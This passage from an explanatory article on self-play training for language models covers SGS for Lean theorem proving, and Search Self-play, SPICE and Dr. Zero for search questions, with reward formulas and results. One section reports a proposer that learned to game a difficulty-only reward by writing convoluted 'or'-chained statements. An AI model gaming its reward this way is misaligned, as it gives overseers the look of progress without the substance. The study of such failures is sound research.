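R_solve is 0 if the solver never succeeds, or if the statement is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement contains unnecessary assumptions. R_guide is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. Bailey and colleagues then rescale the rewards in each batch to lie between 0 and 1.

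If the solver proves a new statement in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy, the reward before rescaling is 0.75 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 4.5. An equally difficult statement with a convoluted conclusion gets a reward of zero.

### How the proposer goes wrong without a guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide's score, the proposer learned to make statements hard by making them convoluted. Their conclusions became long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10 per cent of the target statements have such conclusions, but more than 80 per cent of the proposer's statements came to have them. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. When the reward depends only on difficulty, a convoluted statement scores as well as one that contains a useful idea.

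One target, for example, concerned the sides of a triangle and required the solver to consider different cases. Late in training, the proposer with a guide wrote a related statement that assumed an order for the side lengths, a sensible step towards handling the cases. Without the guide, it wrote a convoluted list of alternatives. The proposer without a guide eventually produced many more statements that the solver could learn from, but its solver proved fewer targets.

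The guide's effect on the final result was nevertheless small. Bailey and colleagues estimate that SGS would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the targets with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 per cent, and this one is only slightly larger.

Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to matter more. When the proposer wrote statements without seeing any targets, and without the guide's score, SGS did no better on the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning. The statements were difficult, but practising on them didn't help with the targets. When the proposer saw the targets but was not trained, SGS beat ordinary reinforcement learning at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of statement this proposer could write.

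The solver can also cause the loop to fail. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a popular training method, its attempts became nearly identical, so it proved each statement either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. SGS then did no better than CISPO alone.

### What 200 rounds achieved

After about 200 rounds, SGS had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, did with four attempts at each. The comparison heavily favours SGS, because its total counts every target the solver proved at least once during training, when it made about 1,600 attempts at each.

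The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer. Bailey and colleagues tuned three versions of it on the same targets and compared SGS with the best. To estimate where each method would end up, they fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

R(G) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (G_mid/G)^B)

G is the number of outputs the model has generated, R_0 is the starting share, and A is the share that the curve approaches as G grows without limit. G_mid is the value of G at which the method has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. The estimated A was 7 per cent higher for SGS than for reinforcement learning alone. SGS passed the estimated A for reinforcement learning alone in fewer than 80 rounds.

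SGS also proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had left unproved after 4 million outputs. This comparison favours SGS, because it had 8 million outputs and the researchers chose targets that the other method had failed to prove. Even so, SGS kept proving more of them throughout the run, and it also did better than sampling many proofs without training. This is stronger evidence than Absolute Zero provides that a loop can help a model find answers it would not otherwise reach in a practical number of attempts.

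The researchers' fitted curve levels off at about two thirds of the targets, so the result is evidence of a higher plateau rather than of unlimited improvement. Some of the remaining statements may be impossible to prove, because a program translated the original problems into Lean and may have introduced errors. The researchers used another model, GPT-5 mini, to find and remove such statements, but it could have missed some.

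SGS also trains on the targets. A correct proof of a target is a discovery for the system, since nobody supplied one, but the main results don't show how well the solver would do on theorems outside the set. The targets also help prevent what Schaul calls a lack of coverage by giving the proposer a fixed goal, which a system that had to choose its own aims would lack.

SGS depended on other outside help too. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's output and revised the guide's scoring rules to penalise the faults they saw. They also had to train the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model produced a usable score only 55 per cent of the time. The guide doesn't learn during self-play, but Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to need one that does, because the statements that help most may change as the solver improves.

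### Loops that learn from documents

Documents can add new facts about the world to a training loop, which a Python interpreter can't do. But the loop still needs a way to establish which answer is right, because the documents don't include grades for its answers.

In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer starts with an answer from a prepared list, such as a person's name. It searches for facts about that person and writes a question whose answer should be the name. A question counts only if the solver can answer it correctly using the documents the proposer found, which stops the proposer from writing impossible questions. Lu and colleagues mix in some unrelated documents to make this check more realistic.

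The solver then tries the same question several times without those documents, using its own searches. It earns a reward for each right answer, and the proposer earns one minus the share of right answers. Another language model judges whether an answer means the same as the one on the list.

Lu and colleagues report improvements on a range of search tests, for models new to this kind of training and for models that had already had some. Their check removes questions that the proposer's documents can't answer, but it doesn't establish that a question has only one right answer. A question about a doctor who wrote a certain kind of book might fit several people, and the solver would lose marks for naming anyone other than the expected person. *SPICE* (2025) also draws its questions from documents. Bailey and colleagues list it among the systems that judge the proposer's questions only by how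 often the solver succeeds.

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, let the proposer write both the question and the answer, using a search engine over Wikipedia. Some questions require one fact and others a chain of up to four. If the solver gets k answers right out of n, the main part of the proposer's reward is

(n − k) / (n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

The reward for a question is 1 if the solver gets it right once in five attempts, and 0.25 if it gets it right four times. Yue and colleagues compare each question's reward with the rewards for other questions that need the same number of facts. They can therefore generate one question at a time, which takes 6 model runs instead of the 20 that their version of the usual method needs.

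The table shows the share of exactly correct answers after each round, averaged over seven sets of questions. The last column gives the score of Search-R1, a version of the same model trained on existing questions and answers.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.326 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.360 | 0.384 |

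Dr. Zero came close to matching Search-R1 without using any of those questions. It also did much better than R-Zero, which scored 0.256 with the smaller model and the same search engine. But most of the progress came early. The untrained models scored 0.270 and 0.304 when given relevant passages. The first round accounts for more than half of the smaller model's gain over that baseline and nearly all of the larger model's. Both models peaked within about 50 training steps in that round, and Yue and colleagues report that further rounds brought little or no improvement. Their headline result for the larger model comes from the second round, before its score fell.

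Fifty steps can't have exhausted the facts in Wikipedia, so the loop stalled for some other reason. Yue and colleagues describe a technical fault in how the system handled text across repeated searches, which made training less stable and affected the larger model more often. Wrong labels may also have contributed. The proposer's instructions require the documents to support each answer, but no separate check enforces this, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are still ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer.
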